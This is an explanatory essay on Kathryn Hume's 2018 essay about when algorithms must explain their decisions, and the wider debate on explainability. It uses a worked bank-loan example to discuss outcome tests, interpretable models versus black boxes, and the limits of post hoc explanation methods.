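# Kathryn Hume and the question of when algorithms must explain themselves

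## Kathryn Hume, the 2018 essay and its reception

Kathryn Hume is a technology executive in Canada who has spent most of her career bringing machine learning from research groups into large companies. In 2018, while vice president of product and strategy at the Toronto startup integrate.ai, she published the essay "When Is It Important for an Algorithm to Explain Itself?" in the management magazine *Harvard Business Review*. The essay was about explainability, the ability to give a person an understandable account of a system's output by any method. Businesses wanted machine learning's predictions but often could not say where a given prediction came from, and they disagreed about how much that mattered.

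### The basic terms, in one loan application

A machine-learning system learns its rule from examples, whereas an ordinary computer program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Suppose a bank has records of 50,000 old loans, showing each borrower's income, debts and missed card payments, and whether the borrower repaid. The system looks for a rule, called a model, that predicts repayment from the other three facts. When someone new applies, the bank enters those three facts about her, and the model produces a prediction, say a 14 percent chance of default. If the bank refuses everyone above 10 percent, with little or no involvement from employees, the refusal is an automated decision.

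A model may be simple enough for a person to follow directly, in which case it is called interpretable. For example, a lender's scorecard might add two points for each card payment missed in the past year and one point if debts exceed half of annual income. The lender refuses anyone who scores five or more. An applicant with three missed payments and modest debts scores six. She can check the sum herself and see that with one fewer missed payment she would have scored four and got the loan. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health*, which deals with algorithms for predicting depression, gives an even simpler example, a linear function of one or two variables, where anyone can grasp how the inputs produce the prediction.

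The bank could instead take the same records, add several hundred more facts about each borrower, and train a deep neural network, a model made of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. The bank's engineers can print every number in the network, but they cannot learn from the printout why this applicant came out at 14 percent, because the figure results from millions of small multiplications and additions, none of which is a reason by itself. Such a model is called a black box. The term also covers models that are obscure only because somebody keeps them secret. If a vendor sells the bank a credit score and withholds the formula, the applicant faces a black box even if the formula is a six-line scorecard that the vendor's staff fully understand.

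A bank that uses a black box can leave it unchanged and explain its decisions afterwards with a separate method. One such method changes the applicant's facts one at a time and records how the output changes. Setting her missed payments to zero lowers the predicted risk from 14 percent to 7, while raising her income by a fifth lowers it only to 13. The bank then tells her that missed payments were the main reason for the refusal. This is a post hoc explanation. It is an inference about a calculation that nobody has followed, whereas the scorecard's explanation is the calculation itself, though the two may look the same on paper.

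Explanations also differ in how much they cover. "You missed three payments" explains one refusal, but a regulator who wants to know how the model treats self-employed applicants in general needs a description of its behaviour across everyone who applies. Researchers often call the first kind of explanation local and the second global. An explanation can also cover the system around the model, including which old loans went into the records, why the bank chose to predict default, and who may overrule a refusal. A bank might document all of that thoroughly and still be unable to explain a single refusal. The difference between explaining one decision and explaining a whole system is important to both Hume's essay and the argument over European law.

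Who is asking also matters. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the questions of people who build a system, such as whether it works as intended, with those of people affected by its decisions, who are more likely to ask "Am I being treated fairly?" or what to do differently next time. In *Explaining why the computer says 'no'*, the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, gives a refused borrower two similar reasons for wanting an explanation. It could make the decision feel fair to her, or it could help her improve a later application. A false explanation might well reassure her, but she needs a true one to help her get the next loan.

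### From literature to machine learning

Hume studied mathematics and comparative literature at the University of Chicago, then earned a doctorate in comparative literature at Stanford. Her dissertation was about habit, or repeated action, as a way of producing knowledge in 17th-century mathematics, philosophy and literature. In an interview with RBC Borealis (2019), the Royal Bank of Canada's machine-learning institute, she said she had come to see it as an inadvertent history of supervised learning. In this branch of machine learning, a system learns from labelled examples, as the bank's system does from loans marked repaid or not repaid.

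Academic jobs were scarce, so Hume went to work for startups in Silicon Valley. O'Reilly's speaker page *Kathryn Hume* (2018), written for a conference that spring, lists a post as principal consultant in Intapp's risk practice. She worked there on data privacy, security and compliance before she had much to do with algorithms.

She entered machine learning through Fast Forward Labs, a New York research firm that helped large companies use new techniques. The software company Cloudera later bought the firm. O'Reilly lists her as its director of sales and marketing, while TWIML's *Selling AI to the Enterprise with Kathryn Hume* (2017), a podcast page from her time there, lists her as its president. One client, a medical device maker, hoped eventually to automate prostate cancer surgery. Fast Forward Labs built software that analyzed video of the operation, identified the four moments that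 tended to carry the highest risk, and guided the human operator through them.

Hume then moved to Toronto to join integrate.ai. The company worked with businesses that had millions of customers, and its software predicted how much each customer would be worth over time and what the business should offer next. A mistake in this kind of prediction usually leads to a poorly targeted offer, which is much less serious than a missed tumour or a refused mortgage. This was Hume's daily work when she wrote about explanation.

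In January 2019 she left for Borealis as director of business development. BetaKit reported the move in *Kathryn Hume joins Borealis AI as director of business development*. She described the job as translating between researchers and bankers, and said that "ethics occurs in the trenches", when people from different departments make tactical choices together while building a system. She later became interim head of Borealis, a vice president of engineering at the bank, and chief technology officer of Tangerine Bank. She now leads AI engineering at the Vector Institute in Toronto, according to the institute's profile *Kathryn Hume*.

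### What companies were worried about in 2018

Hume had been speaking about explanation for some months before the essay came out. On 20 March 2018 she gave a lecture at the University of Toronto on bias and explainability in machine learning. Its abstract, in the University of Toronto Centre for Ethics' *Ethics of AI in Context* (2018), opens with a shift in public discussion over the previous year, from speculative fear of rogue superintelligent systems to criticism of how machine learning can worsen discrimination. Hume promised businesses a framework for holding their systems accountable "in a way that is meaningful to people impacted by systems", and a way to assess trade-offs between accuracy and explainability. She also wanted businesses to look for bias throughout a product's life, not only in the algorithm. The centre's journal lists the talk, under 23 March, as Hume (2018), *Ethical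 Algorithms*.

In April she recorded an interview for a podcast about product management, which reappeared in August as Pendo's *Full Transcript* (2018). She gave the example of a system that analyzes a lung scan and concludes with 95 percent certainty that the patient does not have cancer. The patient naturally asks why. Hume said that deep neural networks are too complex to explain their decisions, which rest on a correlation among data points. She called this a huge social barrier to adoption.

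The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a broad law on the handling of personal data, became applicable the following month, on 25 May 2018. Lawyers disagreed, and still do, about whether and how far it entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions. But in *Trusting The Mind Of A Machine* (2018), the consultancy Oliver Wyman told its readers that firms, at least those doing business in the EU, were now legally required to be able to explain a machine's output to customers.

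Sellers of AI had commercial as well as legal worries. BloombergQuint's *Artificial Intelligence Has Some Explaining to Do*, published after the GDPR took effect, reported that organisations would not spend heavily on software they could not understand and so did not trust. This was especially true in health care, finance and law enforcement, where a bad recommendation does more harm than a poor film suggestion. The article also noted that American insurance laws already required companies to explain why they had refused someone cover or charged them more than a neighbour. Six years later, Babic and Cohen (2024) described an "increasingly vocal push" by policymakers to make algorithms more explainable.

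### The essay and two readers

The essay had been published by 19 August 2018, when Hume discussed it on her blog, Quam Proxime, in *Who's allowed to write about technology?* (2018). This description relies on her summary in that post, not on the essay itself. In the summary, she wrote that many businesses get stuck because they worry about black boxes, when for some uses another measure matters more than an explanation. She also wrote that, on a close reading, the GDPR's right to an explanation concerns the procedures for building and governing a whole system rather than the weight of each input in one decision.

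Hume said openly that she wanted to help businesses innovate, which was also her employer's business. A company that sells predictions to large enterprises will find it easier to sell to customers who don't insist on an explanation for each one. This commercial interest doesn't make her argument wrong, but someone who had been refused a loan would probably have approached the question differently.

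Hume says that two data scientists, both executives at technology companies, wrote to her the day the essay was published. One was pleasantly surprised that someone with her education could write so cogently about machine learning. The other told her that someone with her education had no right to write about it and that she was peddling dangerous hype, since scientists had long had ways to interpret the output of neural networks.

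Hume thought the second reader had judged the essay by its title. Her editor had suggested the title, and she had approved it quickly because she was excited to see the piece published. On reflection, she would have preferred the title to say "an algorithmic system" instead of "an algorithm" and to ask when businesses should consider explainability, since the published wording implied that algorithms have agency. She wrote that she had tried in the essay to widen the discussion from algorithms to the systems and procedures around them.

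Her defence seems mostly fair. Scientists can interpret a neural network's output to some degree, but the question in her title was when a business needs to do so. Still, the criticism had some basis in what Hume had said. In the April interview she had described neural networks as though they were too complex to explain, without mentioning methods that explain an output afterwards. She also conceded in a footnote to the Quam Proxime post that she used "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably and ought to separate them. A reader who takes both words to mean looking inside a network will see a technical claim where Hume meant a question about management. The critic, whom she did not name, is known only through her retelling.

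Much of the rest of the post is about credentials. Hume listed the mathematics missing from her résumé, said she did not want to compete with machine-learning researchers, and objected to a world in which only people with the right doctorate may write about technology that affects everyone. She may well be right about that, but it has no bearing on whether a bank owes an explanation to an applicant it turns down.

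No independent review of the essay, published reply to it or paper citing it has come to light. This is weak evidence about its influence, because the essay was a magazine article for managers, who would have little reason to write a paper about it even if it changed how their companies approve models.

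## Which decisions need an explanation, and of what kind

Hume argued for looking beyond explanation at a press conference in New York, during an artificial intelligence conference hosted by O'Reilly and Intel. O'Reilly lists a session of hers at the conference on 1 May 2018. TechTarget's *With machine learning models, explainability is difficult and elusive* reported what she and the other speakers said at the press conference.

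### Hume's three claims

Hume said that companies that look only at interpretability miss "the 15 other risks" they must deal with before their systems deserve trust. For example, a bank might understand its scorecard perfectly and still have trained it on the decisions of a branch that discriminated.

She also said that asking why an input led to an output is "a causal question imposed upon a correlative system". Hume's remark is right about the causes of default. The bank's model has learned that borrowers who missed card payments defaulted more often, but not whether the missed payments caused the defaults or whether something else, such as losing a job, caused both. If an applicant asks why missed payments count against her, the bank can only answer that missed payments and defaults went together in its old loans. But she may instead be asking what caused her refusal. Hume's remark is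 too pessimistic about that question, because the bank can answer it by rerunning her application without the missed payments.

Her last claim was that inspecting a system's inner workings is only one way to see what it does. A company can also examine how the system's results vary across people, and Hume thought this could provide "meaningful transparency".

Hume and the other speakers stressed that models should become easier to interpret, and Tolga Kurtoglu, head of Xerox's research company PARC, said that some problems absolutely require transparency. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Uber's chief scientist, said that its importance depends on what a company does with the output. He saw no need to hold a model that captions images to the same standard as one that decides who gets a loan. This contrast holds for most captions, but not all. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle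 with a Catch*, recalls that Google's image software once labelled two young Black people as gorillas, and that people then wanted to know which features of the picture had led to the label.

By December 2018 integrate.ai had a written procedure for making such judgments. TWIML's *Operationalizing Ethical AI with Kathryn Hume* (2018) describes it as her newly released white paper. The OECD's *Responsible AI in Consumer Enterprise*, a summary in a catalogue of AI tools, describes the framework as splitting the ethics of a machine-learning system into the many small decisions a team makes while building it. Business and risk staff decide which constraints the situation calls for and what result they want, and the scientists then find the best algorithm within those limits. According to the summary, reviews that start after the system is finished waste time. A bank following this advice would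 decide whether to give refused applicants reasons before training a model, since the answer might rule out a neural network.

There is also a technical reason to start early. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) points out that a doctor can usually reconstruct her reasons months later, but if a system deletes its inputs, nobody has anything to examine. The framework's weakness is that it leaves the judgment to the company. In her March lecture, Hume had promised accountability that would mean something to the people affected, but the summary gives them no part in the decisions.

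### An outcome test on the bank's loans

An outcome test checks how a system's results are distributed across people, without examining the model's inner workings. Suppose that last year 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied to the bank, which approved 600 of the men and 420 of the women. The women's approval rate divided by the men's is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. At the men's rate, the bank would have approved 180 more women. The calculation works equally well for decisions made by a neural network, a vendor's secret formula or loan officers.

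The ratio measures the size of the gap but doesn't identify its source. Suppose that 500 of the men and 200 of the women had no missed payments, and that the bank approved 90 percent of applicants with clean records and 30 percent of everyone else, regardless of sex. It would then approve 450 + 150 = 600 men and 180 + 240 = 420 women. A model that marked women down directly could produce the same totals. To tell the two apart, the bank has to compare men and women with similar records. It should also check whether missed payments predict default equally well for women and men.

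The bank needs to know which customers are women to do any of this. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that the law must let companies collect such facts for testing, because a model's decisions can still depend on sex after it is removed from the inputs. A system can often infer a customer's sex from her shopping.

Suppose the file of one of the 580 women the bank refused lists three missed payments that belong to someone else with the same name. Correcting the mistake would raise the women's approvals to 421 and the ratio to 0.702, but nobody could find the error from either figure. Doshi-Velez and colleagues write that evidence of this kind cannot "assign blame or innocence surrounding a particular decision". If the bank told her that missed payments were the reason, she could spot the error at once.

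They add that some discrimination is visible only across many decisions. Robbins gives the example of an algorithm that classified skin moles more accurately than dermatologists but performed poorly on dark skin. Skin colour was not a factor in classifying any mole as malignant, so no explanation of a single diagnosis would have exposed the problem. Hume was therefore right that outcomes offer a real kind of transparency, but it is mostly useful to the bank and its regulator.

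### When someone can reasonably demand reasons

Doshi-Velez and colleagues wrote their report after a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center had met more than a dozen times. They start from the fact that explanations take time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so hospitals ask only new doctors to do this.

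In their view, society expects a decision-maker to give reasons under three conditions:

- The decision affects somebody else. An investor who loses her own money owes nobody an account of her strategy, but one who loses a client's money may.
- Someone can use the knowledge that the decision was wrong, for instance to pay compensation or decide better next time.
- There is some ground for suspecting an error. A lender may never have looked at the credit report, two nearly identical applicants may have got different answers, or the decision-maker may stand to gain from deciding badly.

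Each condition is a matter of degree. If the injury is serious and easy to put right, weaker evidence of a mistake will do.

A refused loan easily meets the first two conditions, while the offers that integrate.ai's software chose for shoppers barely meet them. Suspicion is harder to establish, because an applicant sees her own refusal but usually neither the data behind it nor what happened to people like her. Robbins asks how someone wrongly refused by an algorithm would ever know she had anything to complain about.

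An outcome test can provide grounds for suspicion where there were none. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that in some American settings, including employment and housing, statistics showing that decisions disproportionately exclude one race or sex are enough to make the decision-maker explain. Hume presented outcome tests as an alternative to explanation, but they may be at least as useful for deciding when to demand one.

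Suspicion also seems to affect how people read explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants recorded their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion. In an exploratory analysis, attention to an explanation depended on how surprising it was. If this holds elsewhere, people could easily miss a wrong explanation that sounds ordinary.

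Doshi-Velez and colleagues want an explanation to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. A bank can often answer all three with a post hoc explanation, without publishing its formula. Trade secrets are therefore a weaker excuse for not explaining a decision than companies tend to suggest.

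### Six things to explain in a Danish agency

A company can also explain many things besides the model. In *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems*, Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2020) studied the Danish Business Authority, a government agency that has about 700 employees, registers companies and looks for fraud. Between August 2018 and January 2020 they held 18 interviews, mostly with data scientists and case workers, and observed the work. They distinguish six kinds of explanation, illustrated here with a system that scores companies for risk.

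| Subject of the explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | The if-then steps that led to this company's score |
| Goals | The developers' tests gave great weight to reputation, so polluting companies score as risky |
| Training data | Medical practices score as risky because the records came from practices in poor areas |
| Input data | Someone measured this company's risk factors inaccurately |
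| Output data | An employee checks the score and makes sure the applicant can get a meaningful reason |
| Environment | The system is receiving data it was never meant for, such as soccer results |

An Australian scandal, which Asatiani and colleagues also discuss, shows why the distinctions matter. The government used a simple system to calculate welfare debts and start collecting them. The algorithm was easy to explain, but neither the staff nor the people who received the demands knew that it combined two incompatible sources of data. They thought the system was a black box and struggled to prove that the debts were wrong. A description of the data would have helped them much more than a description of the formula.

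The Danish agency chose different models for different jobs. Its Company Registration system flags new companies that may be fraudulent. A case worker can't see fraud by looking at a registration form, so she needs to know why a company was flagged. The agency's data scientists rejected a deep neural network as too complex to explain and used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Nobody could work through such a model by hand the way they could a scorecard, but the staff found they could tell fairly easily which factors mattered most.

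The agency's Signature system checks whether scanned founding documents have been signed, and the agency was content to use a neural network for this. If a founder asks why the agency rejected her document, the case worker looks at the page and tells her that the signature is missing. A tester found that the network classified a picture of a wooden toy animal as a signed document. The agency added a filter that blocks images of anything except documents, and it never needed to find out why the network had made the mistake.

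One of the data scientists sensibly proposed that the harder it is for a case worker to see the right answer, the more important it is that the algorithm can explain itself. This rule improves on Ghahramani's contrast because it accounts for how easily people can catch a mistake as well as how much harm the mistake does. Wrongly refusing a loan is both harmful and hard to catch, since no loan officer can look at an applicant and see whether she would have repaid.

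The study covers one well-run public agency, where one of the researchers used to work. None of the agency's systems makes final decisions about citizens or companies, whereas a lender that automates its refusals has no case worker to look at the page.

### Who gets the explanations

In practice, explanations mostly stay inside the company. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools and described what they wanted from them. The other 30 or so, from about 20 organisations, described how their organisations already used explanations.

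Engineers were the most common users of the explanations, mainly to find faults in their own models. Of the eight systems in use that the researchers list, five provided explanations for engineers. In the other three, the explanations went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none of the eight provided them to borrowers or policyholders.

The interviewees had reasons for this. Explanations often disagreed with what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a meaningless correlation. Some took too long to compute while a customer waited, and others risked revealing private data. One research scientist said that managers promoted explainability strongly, but that in some organisations it had become a formality. Interviews on this scale can't show how common any of this is. Most organisations in the second group belonged to the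 Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so the average company may well have explained less to its customers.

Researchers' definitions of explainability, by contrast, mention the user more often than the decision. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) counts the words in papers' definitions, where "user" appears eight times, "decision" six and "output" three. But "user" can mean either the loan officer or the borrower. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, separates the two because an expert such as a loan officer may want to know whether a prediction fits what she knows about lending, a question the borrower doesn't have.

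An explanation designed for the person using an algorithm can leave out the person its decision affects. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) describes a clinician who has to respond quickly to an alert about a high-risk patient. If the explanation is designed for the clinician, the patient, whom the decision affects most, may learn little or nothing. Some professionals do pass on what they learn. Doctors interviewed for *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) used information from AI systems when they talked to patients' spouses and children. But a borrower who applies through a website has no professional to pass that information on.

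She may also need to know what data the model used. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025), reviewing earlier studies, found that people want to understand the input data as well as the model. "Your debts were too high" is of little use to her if she doesn't know whether the bank counted her student loan.

One explanation can't cover everything a customer might ask. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) showed participants three types of explanation of an AI system's decision about an applicant and asked them four questions. The study was designed so that no single explanation was enough to answer all four correctly. It therefore doesn't measure how often this problem occurs, but lenders' customers could easily run into it. A customer who learns that missed payments were the main reason for her refusal will probably wonder how many the bank would tolerate,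 and that explanation doesn't tell her.

### Robbins: explain the decision, whoever makes it

Robbins, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology when he wrote his paper, thinks that the call for explainable AI is misdirected, because the need for an explanation depends on whether a decision is harmful, not on who or what makes it. When his daughter hits her brother, he asks her why, but when she suddenly starts dancing, he can accept a shrug because nobody got hurt. He thinks demanding that AI be explicable in general is as silly as demanding it of children.

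One of Robbins's examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It identified 93 percent of cases, against 73 percent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Rejecting it because it can't provide reasons would lead to avoidable deaths. Robbins says that it cannot cause harm, because any arrest it misses would have gone unnoticed without it. In a footnote he admits that operators might start to take the lack of an alert to mean there is no cardiac arrest. An outcome test could settle this by comparing how many arrests operators miss with and without the software.

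He is much stricter than Hume about loans. He holds that a refusal requires an explanation, and that a bank should therefore not leave the decision to machine learning at all. He argues that an explanation is useful only if someone can check whether the reasons are acceptable. If the bank already knows which reasons are acceptable, it can write them into an ordinary program and does not need machine learning.

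The last step of the argument doesn't follow. A bank may know that missed payments are a fair reason to refuse a loan and height is not, without knowing how many points to deduct for a missed payment. It can learn that from its 50,000 old loans and put the result in a scorecard that anyone can read. Robbins has a good argument against using deep neural networks for loans, but it doesn't apply to every model that learns from data.

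His contrast between results and processes also needs care, as one of his own examples shows. A chess player might find the best move on the board because she thinks it makes the pieces look balanced. The move is good, but nobody should rely on her for the next one. Likewise, a bank that refuses an applicant because of her race has acted wrongly even if she would have defaulted, and only examining the process can reveal that. The decision determines whether the bank owes an explanation, but the bank can give a true one only by examining how it reached the decision.

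### Whether machines face a double standard

If the need for reasons depends on the decision, a bank should apparently owe the same explanation whether a loan officer or a model rejects an application. The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that critics demand more transparency from machines than from people, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. Zerilli and his colleagues would accept the kind of reasons people give one another, which refer to beliefs and aims. A bank could explain that "the system expected you to default because you had missed three payments" without describing the network's layers.

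Psychologists have found some support for this diagnosis. Young (2022) reports work by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues, who think that people wrongly believe they understand how others make decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that humans are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterward, and that American courts cannot make a jury explain why it believed a witness. They recommend holding AI to the same standard of explanation as humans for now.

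In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that this is enough. Human thinking is obscure in ways that are stable and much the same from person to person, so others know roughly what to expect. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change fast. Hill worries that they will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

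*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, a later paper by Zerilli, discusses a network trained to tell wolves from huskies that relied on whether there was snow in the picture. Hardly any person would make that mistake, which supports Hill, but a short post hoc explanation was enough to expose it, which supports Zerilli. He argues that a brief explanation is often enough to judge a decision, provided it reliably predicts what the system will do. Where it doesn't, he accepts that people need a deeper one.

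Hill's argument is stronger for AI systems as a class than for a single bank's model. If the bank retrains its model only on purpose, as the Danish agency does, the same application will get the same answer from one day to the next, and most banks couldn't promise that of their loan officers. The bank can also resubmit one application a thousand times with small changes, which would be impractical with a loan officer. But a fault in the model can affect everyone who applies, while a loan officer's bad habit harms only the people who come to her. It is therefore reasonable to ask more of the model, especially when the bank can run the extra checks so easily.

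## Whether explainable models are less accurate, and whether explanations are true

A bank that promises refused applicants a reason may worry that it will have to use a less accurate model. Hume's March lecture offered businesses help in assessing trade-offs between accuracy and explainability, and many people in machine learning assume such a trade-off exists. The claim is that on a given task the best interpretable model makes more errors than the best black box, so comparing a hastily written scorecard with a carefully tuned neural network doesn't test it.

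The claim that explainable models are less accurate also doesn't apply when a model's decisions are explained afterwards. A bank that keeps its neural network and explains refusals this way loses no accuracy, because the network still makes every prediction, but the explanations may be false.

### What 200 errors cost a lender

Suppose the bank tests both kinds of model on 10,000 past applications whose outcomes it knows. The scorecard is right 88 percent of the time and the network 90 percent, so the scorecard makes 200 more errors. How much those errors matter depends on their type. In the invented figures below, a loan that goes bad costs the bank $5,000, and turning away someone who would have repaid costs it $500.

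| | Scorecard | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to people who default | 300 | 400 |
| Refusals of people who would have repaid | 900 | 600 |
| Total errors | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Cost to the bank | $1.95 million | $2.3 million |

Here the less accurate model, the scorecard, costs the bank $350,000 less. The bank might close the gap by lowering the network's cut-off so that it refuses more people, and it should try this before choosing. But the scorecard also wrongly refuses 300 more people than the network does, and for them it is the worse model.

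A test on clean old records also misses the mistakes people make when they use a model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, and Rudin notes that if people mistype 1 percent of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. If errors are independent, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3 percent of forms with three entries.

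Employees may also have information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. If they could read the formula, they would see the omission and allow for it. A loan officer who hears that an applicant is about to start a better-paid job also has to allow for something the model leaves out. With a scorecard, she can at least see how much income counts.

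### Rudin's case against a general trade-off

In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as incomes and missed payments. She says simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data once it is properly prepared. She also criticises a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and is not based on data.

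Rudin's most relevant evidence for a bank comes from a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data.

She had learned the value of readable models on an earlier project, which predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. The team gained much more by reading the results, correcting the data and trying again. A bank could benefit in the same way. If its scorecard started to reward missed payments, its analysts would know at once that something was wrong with the records.

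Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models to exist. Any dataset is finite, so many different models may fit it about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a model that people can follow, though there is no guarantee that such a model exists for any particular dataset.

Even if a simple model exists, it may be hard to find. One approach is to search for the model that minimises this sum:

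share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in a list. If λ is 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but an algorithm called CORELS can rule out most of them without checking each one. On data from Broward County, Florida, it found the best list in under a minute. The list has three rules and predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

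This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. According to Rudin, COMPAS was not created with machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if its owner published it. The comparison shows that secrecy and 130 questions did not make COMPAS more accurate, but the bank can learn little from it about neural networks.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version, in which whoever deploys the black box must prove that no similarly accurate interpretable model exists. That would be very difficult, since failing to find one doesn't prove there isn't one. Her weaker alternative is more practical. It would make companies report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so the bank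 would have to disclose the interpretable model's 88 percent accuracy alongside the black box's 90 percent.

### The test on nearly 100 datasets

A larger test seemed to support her. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) describes tests on nearly 100 datasets, in which a more explainable model could replace a black box 70 percent of the time without losing accuracy. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* adds that the data covered pricing, medical diagnosis, bankruptcy and shopping. It also mentions an earlier loan-default model, understandable to ordinary customers, that was just under 1 percent less accurate than a black box.

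The researchers used 90 public datasets, each a table with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. They trained models on three-quarters of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The black boxes included neural networks, random forests (large collections of decision trees) and support vector machines, which can draw complicated boundaries between groups. The simple models were decision trees, lists of rules and weighted sums, none with more than seven elements. For each dataset, the researchers compared the best black box with the best simple model.

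The detailed results are less favourable to simple models than the 70 percent figure suggests. The best black box scored higher on about 69 percent of the datasets. The main measure was the F1 score, which for loans would combine the share of predicted defaulters who do default with the share of actual defaulters the model catches. The gap was small on most datasets, so the popular claim seems to hold only if small losses are ignored. The black box scored much higher on a few datasets, and the simple model did on a few others.

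The study may exaggerate how much less accurate interpretable models are, because a twelve-line scorecard was too long to count as simple, even though most applicants could follow one. It may also understate the difference, because the black boxes did not include gradient boosting, the method the Danish agency chose, which often does very well on tabular data.

Black boxes tended to have a bigger advantage when no straight line could separate the two outcomes, and a smaller one when much of the data was irrelevant. The researchers also trained simple models on the best black box's predictions instead of the real outcomes. Where black boxes had the advantage, these copies recovered some of the lost accuracy on average, perhaps because the black box had filtered out noise. The bank could try this too and make its decisions with the copy, so that the explanation and the model would be identical.

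Interpretable methods also differ in which data they handle well. In newer tests on tabular data, methods that search for a short formula or add up a separate curve for each variable did particularly well when the relationships weren't linear. Certain optimised decision trees were very sensitive to one outcome being much rarer than the other, as loan default usually is. A bank that has tried only one interpretable method therefore hasn't shown that it needs a neural network.

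None of this carries over easily to pictures, sound or language. Nobody has a scorecard that can generate text, for example. INSEAD Knowledge lists face detection, medical images, self-driving cars and generative AI among the uses where a black box may be the only feasible choice. Rudin is more hopeful about images. She describes networks that classify a bird by comparing its head or feathers with parts of training pictures, and says they are roughly as accurate as the black boxes they were built from.

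### How an explanation can misdescribe a model

If the bank keeps its neural network, it needs explanations that are true. Rudin argues that a separate model built to explain a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box perfectly, the bank wouldn't need the black box. If the separate model agrees with the network on 90 percent of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in.

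A model built to explain an algorithm may predict every decision correctly and still give the wrong reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Rudin thinks the tool may not use race at all, beyond its links with age and criminal history. Because of those links, the formula could reproduce many of the scores anyway. This undermines the formula as an account of how COMPAS works, though it doesn't settle whether COMPAS is fair.

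LIME, a popular explanation method, limits the problem by explaining one decision at a time. It makes up applicants similar to the real one, asks the black box to score them, and fits a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to the closest matches. If f is the black box, g the simple formula and π(z) the weight of a made-up applicant z, LIME looks for the g that minimises:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + a penalty for complexity

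Suppose the network puts the applicant's risk at 7 percent if she has missed up to two payments and 14 percent if she has missed three or more. She has missed three. If the bank fits a straight line to versions of her with two, three and four missed payments, it will tell her that each one adds 3.5 points to her risk. If it uses every number from zero to six, weighted equally, it will tell her 1.5 points. The bank refuses anyone above 10 percent, so she would conclude from the first explanation that she needs two fewer missed payments, and from the second that she needs three fewer. One fewer would be enough, because the network would then put her risk at 7 percent.

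Changing one fact at a time, as the bank did earlier, can also mislead. Suppose a network rates anyone with either three missed payments or large debts as high risk. An applicant with both will get the same result if the bank removes only one, so neither seems to matter, although together they are the whole reason she was refused.

### Babic and Cohen's objection, and a reply

Babic and Cohen make the general case against such methods in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. They object that these explanations are not unique, are not sincere and come only after the decision. Mathematics doesn't determine which made-up applicants to use or how simple the formula should be, so the same refusal can have several explanations, and an applicant can't safely plan around any one of them. The explanations often don't give the actual reasons for a decision, and without those reasons nobody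 can tell whether blame or resentment is justified.

Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models where they are suitable. Unlike Rudin, they think that in medicine and some other fields an interpretable model may well be less accurate, and that it is better to face this openly than to accept "the fool's gold of explainable AI/ML".

Their argument is convincing against approximations like the straight lines above, but weaker against explanations that come from rerunning the model itself. If the bank reruns the application with two missed payments instead of three and the model approves it, the bank can truthfully tell the applicant that one fewer missed payment would have got her the loan. Lower debts might also have worked, in which case the bank can tell her both.

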